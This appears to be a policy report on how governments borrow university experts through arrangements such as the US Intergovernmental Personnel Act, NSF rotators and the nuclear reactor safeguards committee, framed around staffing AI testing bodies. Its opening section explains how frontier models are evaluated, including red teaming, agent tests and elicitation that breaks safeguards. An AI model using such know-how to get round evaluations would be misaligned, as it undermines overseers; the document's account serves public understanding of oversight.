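# Borrowing university experts to oversee AI: what government staffing arrangements have achieved

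## How governments borrow university staff, and what testing frontier AI requires

An academic staffing arrangement is any formal way for a university employee to work for a government body while keeping the university post. Governments have used these arrangements for decades to get scientific judgment that ordinary civil-service hiring did not supply. Under them, university scientists and economists have managed research grants, advised on nuclear reactor safety and run the economics staff of competition agencies. Since 2023, several governments have also used them to help staff the bodies that test artificial intelligence. The host agency is the body that receives the person, and the home institution is the university or nonprofit that continues to employ them.

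AI is difficult to oversee because the few companies that build and sell the most capable general-purpose models know much more about them than outsiders do. These frontier AI vendors know how they trained a model, which tests they ran on it and which results they chose to publish. Ministries that buy the model for their own offices, regulators and security agencies see only part of this, but they have to judge claims from the company with the most to gain if officials believe them.

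The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, argued for independent testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of work. An outside tester has no stake in the outcome, which matters as much for choosing which risks to test as for the results. A state body can also bring national-security knowledge that a private tester lacks. The institute did not think its tests could certify a model as safe, because the science was too young. Testing therefore gives a government evidence, and somebody inside government has to be able to weigh it.

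### What testing a frontier model takes

Model evaluation is structured testing of an AI model to find what it can do, how people can misuse it and whether its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute says the work starts with risk modelling, before any testing. Staff trace how a capability, such as writing code, could lead to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and try to decide in advance which test result would be alarming. This requires people who know how attackers work, and often sensitive information about those attackers.

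The cheapest tests are automated. The model answers a set of questions, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by specialists in the field. Human experts also score some answers so that staff can calibrate the automatic marker. In agent tests, engineers build software that gives the model tools and lets it recover from errors, then give it a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden string of text in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe how far the model will help with, say, a particular crime. Human uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring what officials want to know, but they are slow and need very careful design, so no agency can run them for every danger.

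A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to draw out what it can do. To draw out more, a process called elicitation, evaluators rewrite prompts, give the model extra training on the task, break its safeguards and improve the surrounding software. They also have to keep the tasks they practise on separate from the tasks they score, or the scores will overstate the model's ability. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much as a determined attacker would. Scores also need a baseline, either from other models or from people, and human baselines vary with the participants' time, expertise, motivation and internet access.

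Testers do all this under time pressure, particularly when a vendor gives access shortly before release. The institute planned on one to two weeks for a light automated round including the report, another one to two weeks for testing with manual work, and several weeks for the deepest testing.

Testing frontier AI requires people who can design and run evaluations, machine learning engineers, specialists in biology and cybersecurity, and people trained in measurement. It also requires the less visible skill of reading a company's evidence critically. This includes asking how hard the company tried to elicit the dangerous ability, whether the safeguards were on during the test, and whom the company chose for the human comparison. Experience running such tests is probably the best preparation for asking these questions.

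Universities have deep expertise in some of these skills. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US could bring in experts during an AI emergency. The study covered crisis response, not routine testing, but the skills overlap heavily. It found that leading computer science departments are strong in adversarial machine learning (attacks on models and defenses against them), robustness, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified). Universities also have long-established biology and cybersecurity departments. Uplift studies are controlled experiments with human subjects, which psychologists, medical researchers and statisticians at universities run routinely.

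Daily engineering on the newest models is much rarer in universities. The Institute for Law & AI judged that private companies have nearly the full range of relevant skills, along with practical experience of the systems most likely to cause trouble, while academics can struggle to turn theory into quick operational answers. Its interviewees thought that people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field such as biology were exceedingly rare. A university can lend one specialist in each field, but they need more time to learn each other's technical language than a crisis allows. The US Commerce Department's testing center, then named CAISI and since autumn 2026 CAISSI, also had few permanent staff, with slightly more than 20 people when the study appeared.

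### The main arrangements

Governments can bring in university experts in several ways, which differ in who pays and how much authority the expert receives. The table compares these with direct hiring.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who employs | Usual length | Can the person take official decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment (US) | Host agency, home institution or both; sometimes a foundation | Usually the home institution | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Sometimes; agencies' rules differ |
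| Secondment (UK and Europe) | By agreement; often the host repays the salary | Home institution | Months to a few years | As far as the agreement and the host's rules allow |
| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution or a fellowship | Home institution | Months to a few years | No |
| Expert or consultant appointment (US) | Agency, up to a cap; the person may waive pay | Agency, alongside any outside job | Occasional work without limit, otherwise one-year terms | No final decisions on policy |
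| Part-time advisory committee | Agency, often little more than fees or expenses | Home institution | A few meetings a year over a fixed term | No, advice only |
| University-hosted center | Government, by grant or contract | University | Several years, renewable | No |
| Direct hiring | Agency | Agency | Permanent or fixed term | Yes, within the authority of the post |

Of the borrowing routes here, only expert and consultant appointments can bring in people from AI companies as easily as from universities. The Institute for Law & AI points out that these appointees may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do, so an agency with its own evaluation team would have to define the outsider's task narrowly. The 2025 pay cap is about $163,000 a year, before local supplements. A separate US authority lets agencies appoint college faculty for up to 130 working days a year without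 any agreement with the university, which may save time.

University-hosted centers let experts do government work at their own universities. The Defense Department sponsors several, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which give federal agencies long-term access to a university's specialists without a new competition for each task. Advisory committees take the least of a professor's time. In the US they fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a transparency law. *Working with academics*, a primer for agencies from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that officials who want something less formal can stay outside the act by keeping a study group small and asking it for knowledge and education, not for specific advice on a program.

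The academic calendar limits all of these arrangements. A sabbatical usually lasts one or two semesters, and June and January are the natural starting dates. Government work rarely counts toward tenure, which gives junior faculty reason to stay away, so agencies tend to get senior people. This can be a drawback in AI, where doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers often do the hands-on technical work.

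### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The best documented of these arrangements is the US one. The first stated purpose of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) was to help state and local governments build up their own staff, not to bring professors to Washington. *Governing by Assignment*, by four Stanford law scholars (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), traces how that changed. Federal grants to states and localities rose from $11 billion in 1965 to $77.9 billion in 1978, and Congress worried that the governments spending the money lacked trained people. The Act offered them grants, training and advice on personnel management, and its mobility program let federal employees go to work for them and let outsiders work for the federal government.

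The grants ended in 1981 under the Reagan administration, but the mobility program survived and grew. Today "an IPA" means an assignment under it or the person on one. Congress opened the program to Native American tribes in 1975, to certain nonprofits in 1978, and in 1994 to federally funded research and development centers, which are government-sponsored research organizations outside the government. The main direction of assignments had reversed by 1975, when most agencies were using the program to bring in people from universities and nonprofits, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024).

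Cui and colleagues distinguish four uses of the Act. In the original use, localism, federal staff are sent to strengthen other governments. The Environmental Protection Agency made 205 such assignments to states and localities between fiscal years 1984 and 1988, but it had only eighteen assignees in total between mid-2016 and mid-2019. In the second use, staffing, a federal agency fills ordinary jobs with outsiders. At the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, assignees made up 12.3 percent of full-time-equivalent staff in 2022. In the third, leadership, an administration puts an assignee in a senior post. The temporary head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division in early 2021 was an assignee. In the fourth, projects, experts do a limited piece of work, often part-time. The tax authority's Joint Statistical Research Program, for example,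 admits outside researchers as assignees so that they can work with its data.

The scholars draw these distinctions because a criticism of one use may not apply to another. A professor who analyzes tax data, for example, raises few of the concerns raised by a professor who runs a division. For AI testing, the distinction between staffing and projects matters most. Building one set of biology questions is a project that can end, but testing models is ongoing work because vendors release new ones all the time. An agency that uses assignees for this work will have to replace them indefinitely or train its own people.

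### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose a federal agency wants a computer scientist from a state university to lead its tests of AI agents. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guidance page from the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal personnel policy, says that an assignment should serve the two organizations, not the wishes of the individual. The position is not advertised on the federal jobs site, and the Partnership for Public Service notes that agencies and candidates usually find each other through personal networks.

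The current regulation, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), opens assignments to people who have held a career position for at least 90 days at an accredited US college or university, a state, local or tribal government, a federally funded research center or a qualifying nonprofit. One of the nonprofit's principal functions must be providing advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. An agency must first certify the nonprofit based on its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of nonprofit status, and can do so only once it has a particular candidate in mind. The certification is permanent, and other agencies may accept it.

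For-profit companies, including for-profit frontier AI vendors, cannot lend their engineers this way. The same rules exclude unaffiliated researchers. OPM also excludes students employed as research or teaching assistants, which rules out many of the doctoral students whose detailed knowledge of the models makes universities attractive for AI work.

The agency, the university and the scientist then sign a written agreement that sets out the duties, goals, supervisor, salary, split of costs and applicable conflict-of-interest laws. It should also guarantee the scientist's right to return to the old job or a comparable one. The agency does not need OPM's approval, but the Partnership for Public Service estimates that the paperwork takes three to six months on average, and sometimes a year. A pre-release test lasts weeks, so borrowed staff can help only if they are in place before the model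 arrives.

Most assignees come on detail, meaning they stay on the university's payroll and count as federal employees only for limited purposes. *Publication of Final Rule to Clarify the Status of IPA Detailees* (Office of Government Ethics, 2006) confirms that these include the federal standards of conduct. Other assignees receive a temporary federal appointment on the government pay scale. For a detail, the agency may repay the university all, some or none of the salary, and in principle the side that benefits more pays more. How often universities absorb the cost is unclear. The Partnership for Public Service calls agreements without reimbursement exceptionally rare, but Cui and colleagues found that many academics come without full repayment.

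Even when an agency fully reimburses a university, borrowing an academic can cost less than hiring a contractor. One evaluation office in the General Services Administration repays universities $175,000 a year for a senior academic. Cui and colleagues convert this to about $88 an hour, compared with an average of $239 for contractors on similar work. The real saving is probably smaller, because a contractor's rate also covers management and overheads that the agency must provide for an assignee.

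The assignment can last up to two years, full-time, part-time or as needed, and the parties can extend it for two more. After four continuous years, the scientist must return to the university for at least twelve months before another assignment. A gap of 60 days or less does not restart the four-year count. Either institution can end the arrangement at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible, and it ends automatically if the scientist leaves the university. Federal employees on assignment elsewhere must afterwards serve the government for an equal period, but visiting scientists have no such obligation. OPM tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent posts.

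The rules are least settled on what a scientist may decide while working in the agency. OPM's current guidance lets assignees lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but not rate or discipline federal staff. The Partnership for Public Service is stricter, advising that people on detail cannot sign documents or issue grants or policies. Practice has been looser, and Cui and colleagues document assignees who testified before Congress for their agencies and signed consent decrees and settlement agreements. They also found that departments' own rules conflict over supervision.

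The legal risk grows when an assignee fills a standing post and makes decisions that bind the government, because the Constitution prescribes how such officers are appointed. The scholars propose having a federal supervisor ratify the assignee's decisions. In AI testing, the visiting scientist would run the evaluation and a government employee would sign the finding, which would be a weak check unless the employee knew enough to disagree.

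### Why a filled post proves little

Nobody can reliably count the people brought in through the IPA, which would be the obvious way to judge the program. MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, reported that a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found that OPM lacks the data to know how often agencies use it. The review, *Personnel Mobility Program*, looked at four agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments. Outside participants made up less than one percent of those agencies' civilian workforce in any year, according to HSToday, a homeland-security news site. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reports that the Defense Department counted 64 participants in fiscal 2020 but could not say whether some of its components had others. Officials blamed poor awareness of the program and limits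 on salary.

Even a complete count of borrowed staff would mislead, because an agency may borrow someone chiefly to get around a cap on its headcount. A 1974 ruling by the government's chief auditor held that staff on detail from state governments do not count against the cap, and critics were already complaining of this practice in the 1970s. In such a case the borrowed person fills the post and does the work, but the agency is no better able to do the job alone. The existence of a program is even weaker evidence of results. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) examined a scheme that let federal cybersecurity employees rotate between agencies. In total, 634 people applied and eight completed an assignment, and OPM has since effectively halted the scheme.

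Four questions better capture what a government needs from borrowed experts. The first is whether they did the work, which in AI testing means finishing sound evaluations in time for an official to act on them.

Another question is whether the agency could do the work after the borrowed staff left. This ability, called durable competence, depends on permanent staff who learned from the visitors, and on tools and records that stay behind. The IPA does little to support it. OPM's list of what an agreement should contain includes how the assignee will use new skills afterwards, but not a plan for handing the work over to agency staff. Borrowed staff are also poorly placed to fill this gap because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, managing projects and hiring specialists are hard to do on a short stay.

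It also matters whether the experts were independent of the AI companies they judged. A professor on loan is still employed by a university, and either may have financial or research ties to one of those companies. Federal ethics rules apply more easily to the professor's own interests than to the university's general dependence on industry money.

Governments can easily lose temporary staff after a political change, since an agency can end an assignment on short notice or decline to renew it. Ministers can also make assignments harder to arrange. The US Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2025) reminded contracting officers that certain assignments of staff from the department's contractor-run laboratories need the Secretary's personal approval. Agencies can lose direct hires too. The Department of Homeland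 Security recruited roughly 50 specialists for an AI Corps in 2024, and the Institute for Law & AI found that by the following year a number of them had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid departure.

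## Rotating scientists at the US National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has borrowed academics, whom it calls rotators, on a larger scale and for longer than any other US agency. Most are IPA assignees, who stay on their university's payroll. A smaller group take unpaid leave from their universities and become temporary federal employees with capped salaries. NSF had a budget of about $9 billion in fiscal 2024 and pays for roughly a quarter of federally supported basic research at American colleges and universities. It does not regulate anyone, and the main decision its rotators help make is which scientists to fund.

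### What a rotator does

Most rotators work as program directors, also called program officers, and handle proposals in their own scientific field. A program director chooses outside experts to review each proposal, then recommends which projects to fund. The reviewers only advise, so the program director has real discretion, but a division director has to agree with the recommendation. A former staff member told Science (2025) that concurring with these recommendations is a division director's main job. In fiscal 2014, review panels evaluated 48,100 proposals and NSF made about 11,000 new awards.

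GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) reports that NSF had 506 program directors in fiscal 2016, of whom 139 were IPA assignees and 39 were rotators of the other kind. In November 2017, rotators also led six of the seven scientific directorates, the large units that each cover a broad area such as engineering or biology. NSF usually gave a rotating head a career deputy, though it had no rule requiring this. One federal program director described a rotator who took an executive post without a career deputy and had so much to learn that the first year was inefficient.

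NSF wants turnover because, unlike other major federal research funders, it has no researchers of its own. Its permanent staff cannot keep up with a field by working in agency laboratories, so it brings in people who were recently doing research. It also hopes that rotators will return home and explain its review process to colleagues, who are its future applicants and reviewers. The drawback is that staff are always leaving, and NSF acknowledged in its workforce plan for 2011 to 2014 that it struggled to hand work over smoothly.

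Cui and colleagues count 58 IPA assignees at NSF in 1989. The number tripled between 1990 and 1997 and nearly doubled between 1999 and 2023, so that assignees came to fill about one NSF post in eight. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) reported that IPA assignees made up less than one percent of the workforce at each of the five other science agencies its auditors contacted, and seldom managed anyone there.

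NSF pays IPA assignees from its research appropriation and its own employees from a separate operating account. Adding another rotator therefore does not draw on the operating budget, which may explain part of the growth, but it leaves less money for grants.

### What rotators cost

NSF's independent inspector general compared all 184 full-time IPA assignees working on August 1, 2012 with permanent employees in equivalent posts. Borrowing them cost about $6.7 million a year more than hiring permanent staff would have, or roughly $36,000 per person. Higher salaries accounted for $3 million. Most of the rest went on living expenses near Washington, benefits, and trips home to continue research, which could take up to 50 working days a year. NSF also paid rotators up to $10,000 a year to replace lost consulting income. Fifty-four rotators earned more than $179,700, then the highest salary of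 any federal employee there, and one earned $301,247.

The salary figure probably overstates the net cost, because the auditors added up the excess for every rotator paid more than the average permanent employee but did not subtract the savings on rotators paid less. However, they also did not estimate the cost of constantly recruiting replacements.

NSF's main remedy was to make universities share the cost. It had long asked for a voluntary contribution of 15 percent of salary and benefits, but in 2012 it received a contribution for only 32 of the 184 rotators. From fiscal 2017 it required 10 percent for new assignments unless it granted a waiver. It also stopped compensating rotators for lost consulting income and limited paid trips home to 12 a year. Of the first 55 rotators under the new rule, 54 came from institutions that paid at least the required share. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022),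 NSF's own evaluation, reports that 90 percent of assignments included a contribution in fiscal 2020, up from 50 percent in 2016. From 2019, rotators cost less than comparable federal employees.

That comparison covers only salaries and benefits. Living expenses and research travel came to about $4.2 million in fiscal 2017, according to GAO's figures, so rotators may still have cost more in total. Some of the apparent saving also came from federal employees becoming more expensive.

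The rule does not seem to have hurt recruitment. One rotator told GAO that small or public universities might struggle to pay, but the number of IPA assignees rose from 174 to 201 between fiscal 2017 and 2020, and the share from institutions outside the research-intensive group also grew over roughly the same period. NSF was more cautious about capping salaries because its task force expected a cap to drive away computer scientists and engineers in particular. In 2017, 36 of the 63 rotators paid above the federal executive maximum worked in the computing and engineering directorates.

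### What the audits could not find

NSF also sends its own employees to universities and other organizations. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2001) examined the files of all 45 employees sent between 1995 and 2000. NSF had followed the rules and paid about 78 percent of the cost, but it did not routinely record what the assignments achieved. Of the 33 people who had finished their assignments, 14 had left NSF without completing the federal service they owed in return. Agencies can waive the resulting debt, and often do when someone retires.

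GAO found a similar gap when it reviewed incoming rotators in 2018. It analyzed ten years of staffing and cost data, read every IPA agreement from fiscal 2017 and interviewed seven current and former staff, too few to generalize from. The number of IPA assignees had been fairly stable over the decade, and they accounted for about 12 percent of the workforce and 17 percent of staff costs. NSF had no agency-wide plan for balancing rotators with career staff and had never fully evaluated what rotators contributed to its scientific mission. Officials said their contribution was hard to evaluate because rotators blend into the permanent workforce.

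NSF had also been slow to evaluate rotators' performance. *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?* (Lerner, 2015), the inspector general's testimony to Congress, cites an earlier audit which found that NSF did not require annual performance evaluations for IPA assignees, even those doing the same jobs as federal executives. NSF began asking for performance plans in 2011. For the 2013–2014 cycle, it received appraisals for ten executive rotators and 107 program-level rotators.

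GAO has since closed both of its 2018 recommendations as implemented. NSF introduced a staffing tool that prompts managers to discuss their mix of rotators and permanent staff, and GAO accepted Freyman's study as the evaluation. That study measured costs and the geographic, institutional and ethnic diversity of rotators, but not whether they picked better research than career program directors. A fair comparison would be difficult because grants take years to produce results and NSF does not assign proposals at random. The most direct judgment of quality dates from 2004, when a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration interviewed a small set of people involved, found rotators well qualified and recommended keeping them.

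Government-wide records on the IPA are worse. In GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), officials testified that OPM had been cutting its staff and oversight for the program since about 1980. OPM reported 1,386 agreements for fiscal 2000, about 82 percent of them incoming. But the Department of Veterans Affairs, with more than 200,000 employees, had not coded its data as OPM asked, so nobody could tell how many people it had sent out. GAO's 2022 review found OPM's data still inadequate, but NSF was not among the four agencies it examined.

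### When a rotator's own university applies

Rotators come from universities that seek NSF funding, and they usually return to them. To guard against conflicts of interest, NSF bars rotators from handling proposals from their home institution. They must also give up the leadership of their existing NSF projects before they arrive, and may not apply for new grants during their stay. Former rotators can apply as soon as they leave, but during a one-year cooling-off period they may not discuss proposals with NSF officials, so a colleague, called a substitute negotiator, must do so for them.

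NSF has had trouble enforcing the cooling-off rule since its inspector general's office was new. In *The Scientist*, the journalist Mervis described an early breach involving a University of Maryland sociologist who had been a program director. When the inspector general objected, officials promised to do better next time.

Lerner (2015), in *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest*, describes a more serious case. A researcher joined NSF as a program officer in March 2012. Her conflict of interest was known beforehand, but nobody wrote a plan for managing it. She had often signed letters supporting other people's proposals, and she and her supervisor agreed that she would pass such proposals to colleagues. She still handled several that included letters from her university, and she recommended funding one that included a letter she had written herself and whose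 leaders she had recently worked with. She took the required ethics training on the last permitted day of the year, and her first financial disclosure was blank and more than ten months late.

The ethics official learned of this after about a year and recommended an independent check of the awards. Managers let the rotator's supervisor oversee the check, although he had openly defended her. The reviewer saw little justification for the main award, but the supervisor told managers that the review had found no bias. Investigators later concluded that he had lied. For a second check, managers chose someone from another directorate and did not tell her about the conflict. When investigators told her, she said NSF should not have made the award.

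Soon after the rotator left, her university applied for $14 million with her as project leader. NSF's system should have shown a cooling-off warning, but she applied under a new identification number that carried none. Investigators could not determine exactly who had created the number.

This was one rotator in one division, and Lerner did not know whether the problems were widespread. Auditors tested the safeguards across the agency for the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017). They searched the award records for program officers who had made recommendations on proposals from their own institutions, and reported none. Recusal therefore seems to have worked in most cases, but only because people complied, since NSF's software displayed a warning that staff could click past. The auditors asked three rotators to open awards from which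 they should have been barred, and all three could. One division director could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal. NSF declined to change the software, saying that the risk was very low and a fix would cost more than it was worth.

The other safeguards were weaker. Three rotators submitted full proposals during their stay in 2014, and NSF funded two of them, one for $783,506 on the day the rotator's assignment ended. The agency's lawyers regarded two of the three as continuations of earlier work, which the rules allow. In a sample of 11 awards to recent rotators, two had no substitute negotiator. Disclosure improved, with about three quarters of rotators filing their financial statements on time in 2015, counting extensions, and 94 percent in 2016. A later audit of how NSF vets incoming assignees produced five recommendations, and the NSF Office of Inspector General lists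 two as still open. One is for NSF to make sure that problems found in vetting reach somebody who can resolve them.

### The cuts of 2025

NSF was already under pressure to take rotators out of management. GAO's 2022 review had criticized OPM's guidance on supervision as unclear, and in July 2022 OPM issued its present limits on what assignees may do as managers, but NSF kept using rotators as supervisors. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found 27 rotators in supervisory posts in October 2024, including half of the 36 division directors. They supervised 197 of the agency's 2,002 staff directly and another 827 people indirectly. OPM had told NSF the previous month that this was not allowed, but over the next three months the agency still had four supervisory vacancies open to rotators.

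The Trump administration's cuts then changed the whole agency. NSF suspended hiring on January 20, 2025. In April it canceled more than 400 grants and its director resigned, as Zhang (2025) reported for FYI, a science policy news service. NSF officials then decided to abolish the agency's divisions and remove their leaders, saying they wanted fewer senior executive posts. Between January and July, NSF lost nearly 600 people, a third of its staff, according to the staff union's chapter president, quoted in Government Executive (2025).

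Managers planned a much deeper cut for rotators. *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2025 internal memo with a plan to reduce their number from nearly 400 to about 70. The starting figure is higher than the inspector general's count of about 300 non-federal staff in October 2024, probably because it includes rotators on the federal payroll. It is unclear how close NSF has come to 70. Its chief management officer told the governing board in February 2026 that leaders had sought skills that would support the administration's priorities and had not renewed temporary appointments that were a poor match.

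NSF now says that no rotator supervises a federal employee. Career staff hold the new post of directorate head in seven of the eight directorates, and the eighth post was vacant in May 2026. All seven had been deputies, and their time at NSF ranged from five years to more than twenty. Four assistant directors remained, three of them on loan from universities. In April 2026 the White House dismissed NSF's whole governing board.

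### Judging the rotator model

For decades, rotating scientists helped NSF decide on tens of thousands of proposals a year. The task suits borrowed academics because professors already review each other's research plans. Nobody has shown whether rotating scientists chose better projects than permanent staff would have.

NSF never planned to do without rotating scientists, because it borrowed them to keep its scientific knowledge current. It also kept a core of career staff who could run the agency. In December 2016, 52 percent of program officers were permanent, and one rotator told GAO that permanent staff were good at training newcomers. Career deputies could therefore take over the directorates in 2025. NSF has lasting competence in grant-making, but this came from keeping experienced employees alongside the rotators, and there is little evidence that the rotators trained them. It will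 take years to see whether the remaining staff can keep up with new science.

NSF's experience with conflicts of interest is a poor guide for a body that tests AI. A rotator recused from one university's proposals still has plenty of other work, and NSF has hundreds of other program directors who can handle those proposals. An agency testing AI models deals with only a few vendors, so a specialist with ties to one of them may lose a large part of the job. NSF's rotators also had no power over a company that might later fund their research. The main risk at NSF was favoritism toward colleagues, which its written rules addressed better than its enforcement did.

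Rotators had survived earlier changes of government, and their numbers grew during Trump's first term. But in 2025 their temporary status made them easy to remove. NSF planned to cut more than four in five of its rotators, compared with the one in three the union reported for the staff as a whole.

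## Part-time academic experts in nuclear reactor safety

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear reactors in the US, all owned by the government, had only a small technical staff, so it asked part-time outsiders to judge whether the reactors were safe. Some were university professors, and others worked in industry or at national laboratories that the AEC funded. A committee descended from that first group still advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975. Its members question designers, give an opinion and return to their own jobs. Unlike NSF's rotators, they do not manage staff or make decisions for the agency.

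### Judging reactors before there was a staff

The AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947, with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman. In late 1950 it added a committee on where to build reactors, and in July 1953 it merged the two into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*.

Teller's committee could not learn by trial and error, because one failed reactor might endanger a whole city. It asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. One original member, an engineer, thought that safeguards had to come from experience, not theory, and resigned after the first meeting. By 1951 the AEC had turned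 the committee's procedure into a standard report in which designers had to describe the possible accidents, the site and the population nearby.

In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, describes committee members' alarm about the AEC's reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, where they feared a more powerful runaway reaction than anyone had imagined. Teller said that the committee was about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, credited it with starting a lasting habit of candor, in a remark that the American Nuclear Society repeated in 2023. But the AEC's commissioners did not ask the committee how to weigh safety against the AEC's other aims, because they considered that their own job.

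Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and told the AEC to both promote and regulate the new industry. The committee soon had more work than its part-time members could handle. It had met 20 times between 1947 and 1953, then met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955. That month the AEC created a full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards.

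### The Fermi reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to be a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and liquid sodium would cool it.

The closest experience came from EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows as the core heats up, but in EBR-I it could speed up under some conditions. On November 29, 1955, scientists were studying this behavior when an operator misunderstood an instruction and used a slow shutdown method. The whole incident took about two seconds, and part of the core had already melted when the chief scientist hit the fast shutdown control.

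The safeguards committee met the company's representatives in June 1956. Academics advised both sides, and the company's consultants included the Cornell physicist Hans Bethe and a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan. In a letter dated June 6, the committee told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It wanted proof that the instability in EBR-I could not occur in the new design. It also asked for faster work on a larger test reactor and for experiments on whether a melting core could break through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.

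All the members supported the letter, but they disagreed about how likely the experiments were to settle their doubts. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95 percent confident that they would, and said that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 percent. Even so, he wanted a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always brought surprises, and that some would be matters of "apparently trivial detail" that nobody would think to test for. He believed the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the country should accept.

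The commissioners were under pressure to approve the reactor. Before the committee met, the company had chosen August 8 for its groundbreaking ceremony, and Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee in June that he intended to attend. In July the company promised to run many of the tests the committee wanted. The AEC's staff concluded that engineers could solve the problems during construction, and recommended a conditional construction permit that left the decision on operation for later. The commissioners agreed, three to one, and the AEC issued the permit on August 4.

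The AEC only partly overruled the committee. The committee's doubts changed the research plan and the terms of the permit, but did not stop construction near a large city. Its chairman, Rogers McCullough, told the commissioners that his view had not changed since June. A week later, he wrote to his colleagues that, in his opinion, the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to more research.

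The AEC also tried to keep the letter private. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against the permit, had already read its conclusions to the House subcommittee. When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked for the full text, the commissioners wanted it to remain confidential. In October the commissioners learned that Harold Price, who ran their licensing division, had given the company a copy in June, and they released the letter to the public.

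Three labor unions challenged the permit, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the AEC's position in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The reactor received its operating license in December 1965. On October 5, 1966, two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted, as J. Samuel Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom* (1992), the NRC's own history of nuclear regulation in the 1960s. Two pieces of zirconium, which engineers had added to limit the damage from a meltdown, had broken loose and blocked the flow of sodium. The company had not shown them on its construction drawings. The accident did not seriously threaten the public. The committee had worried most about other kinds of failure in 1956, but this was the kind of overlooked detail that Brooks had feared.

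### What Congress wrote into law in 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led the Joint Committee during the dispute, proposed in March 1957 to make the safeguards committee a statutory body. It would review every power reactor application and publish its reports, and the AEC would hold a public hearing on each application.

AEC officials objected. Price expected published reports to be less candid, and Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, worried that qualified people would refuse to serve if their individual positions became public. Anderson succeeded by attaching the proposal to the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover part of the damage from a nuclear accident. General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on a large reactor without such a law, and the AEC accepted Anderson's conditions to get the law passed. President Eisenhower signed the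 act on September 2, 1957.

Representative Chet Holifield tried to go further with an amendment barring the AEC from licensing any reactor on which the committee had reported unfavorably, but the House overwhelmingly rejected it. The committee was therefore guaranteed to exist and could make its views public, but it could not veto a license.

Publishing the committee's reports worked less well than Anderson had hoped. The reports were short letters that combined the views of ten to fifteen experts and showed little of the work or disagreement behind them. Applicants usually settled technical disputes with the staff and the committee before the public hearing. From September 1957 to the summer of 1962, no member of the public contested an application. Still, most outsiders regarded the committee as the final technical authority on reactor safety, and the AEC could no longer hide an unfavorable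 report on a particular reactor.

Experts without this legal protection had less influence over what the public learned. In 1964 the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update a 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident. They estimated that such an accident could cause $17 billion in damage, and one of them told colleagues that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. The AEC showed drafts to an industry committee, whose members urged it not to publish the results. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter without the figures. When a critic asked for the study, a commissioner replied that no new report existed.

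### Core meltdown and emergency cooling

By the mid-1960s, utilities were ordering much larger reactors, which weakened the AEC's assumption that the containment building would hold even if the core melted. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the core keeps giving off heat, at first about 7 percent of the previous level. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel unless emergency systems quickly supply more water. Experts had been confident that containment would hold in small reactors, but the new ones produced far more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion.

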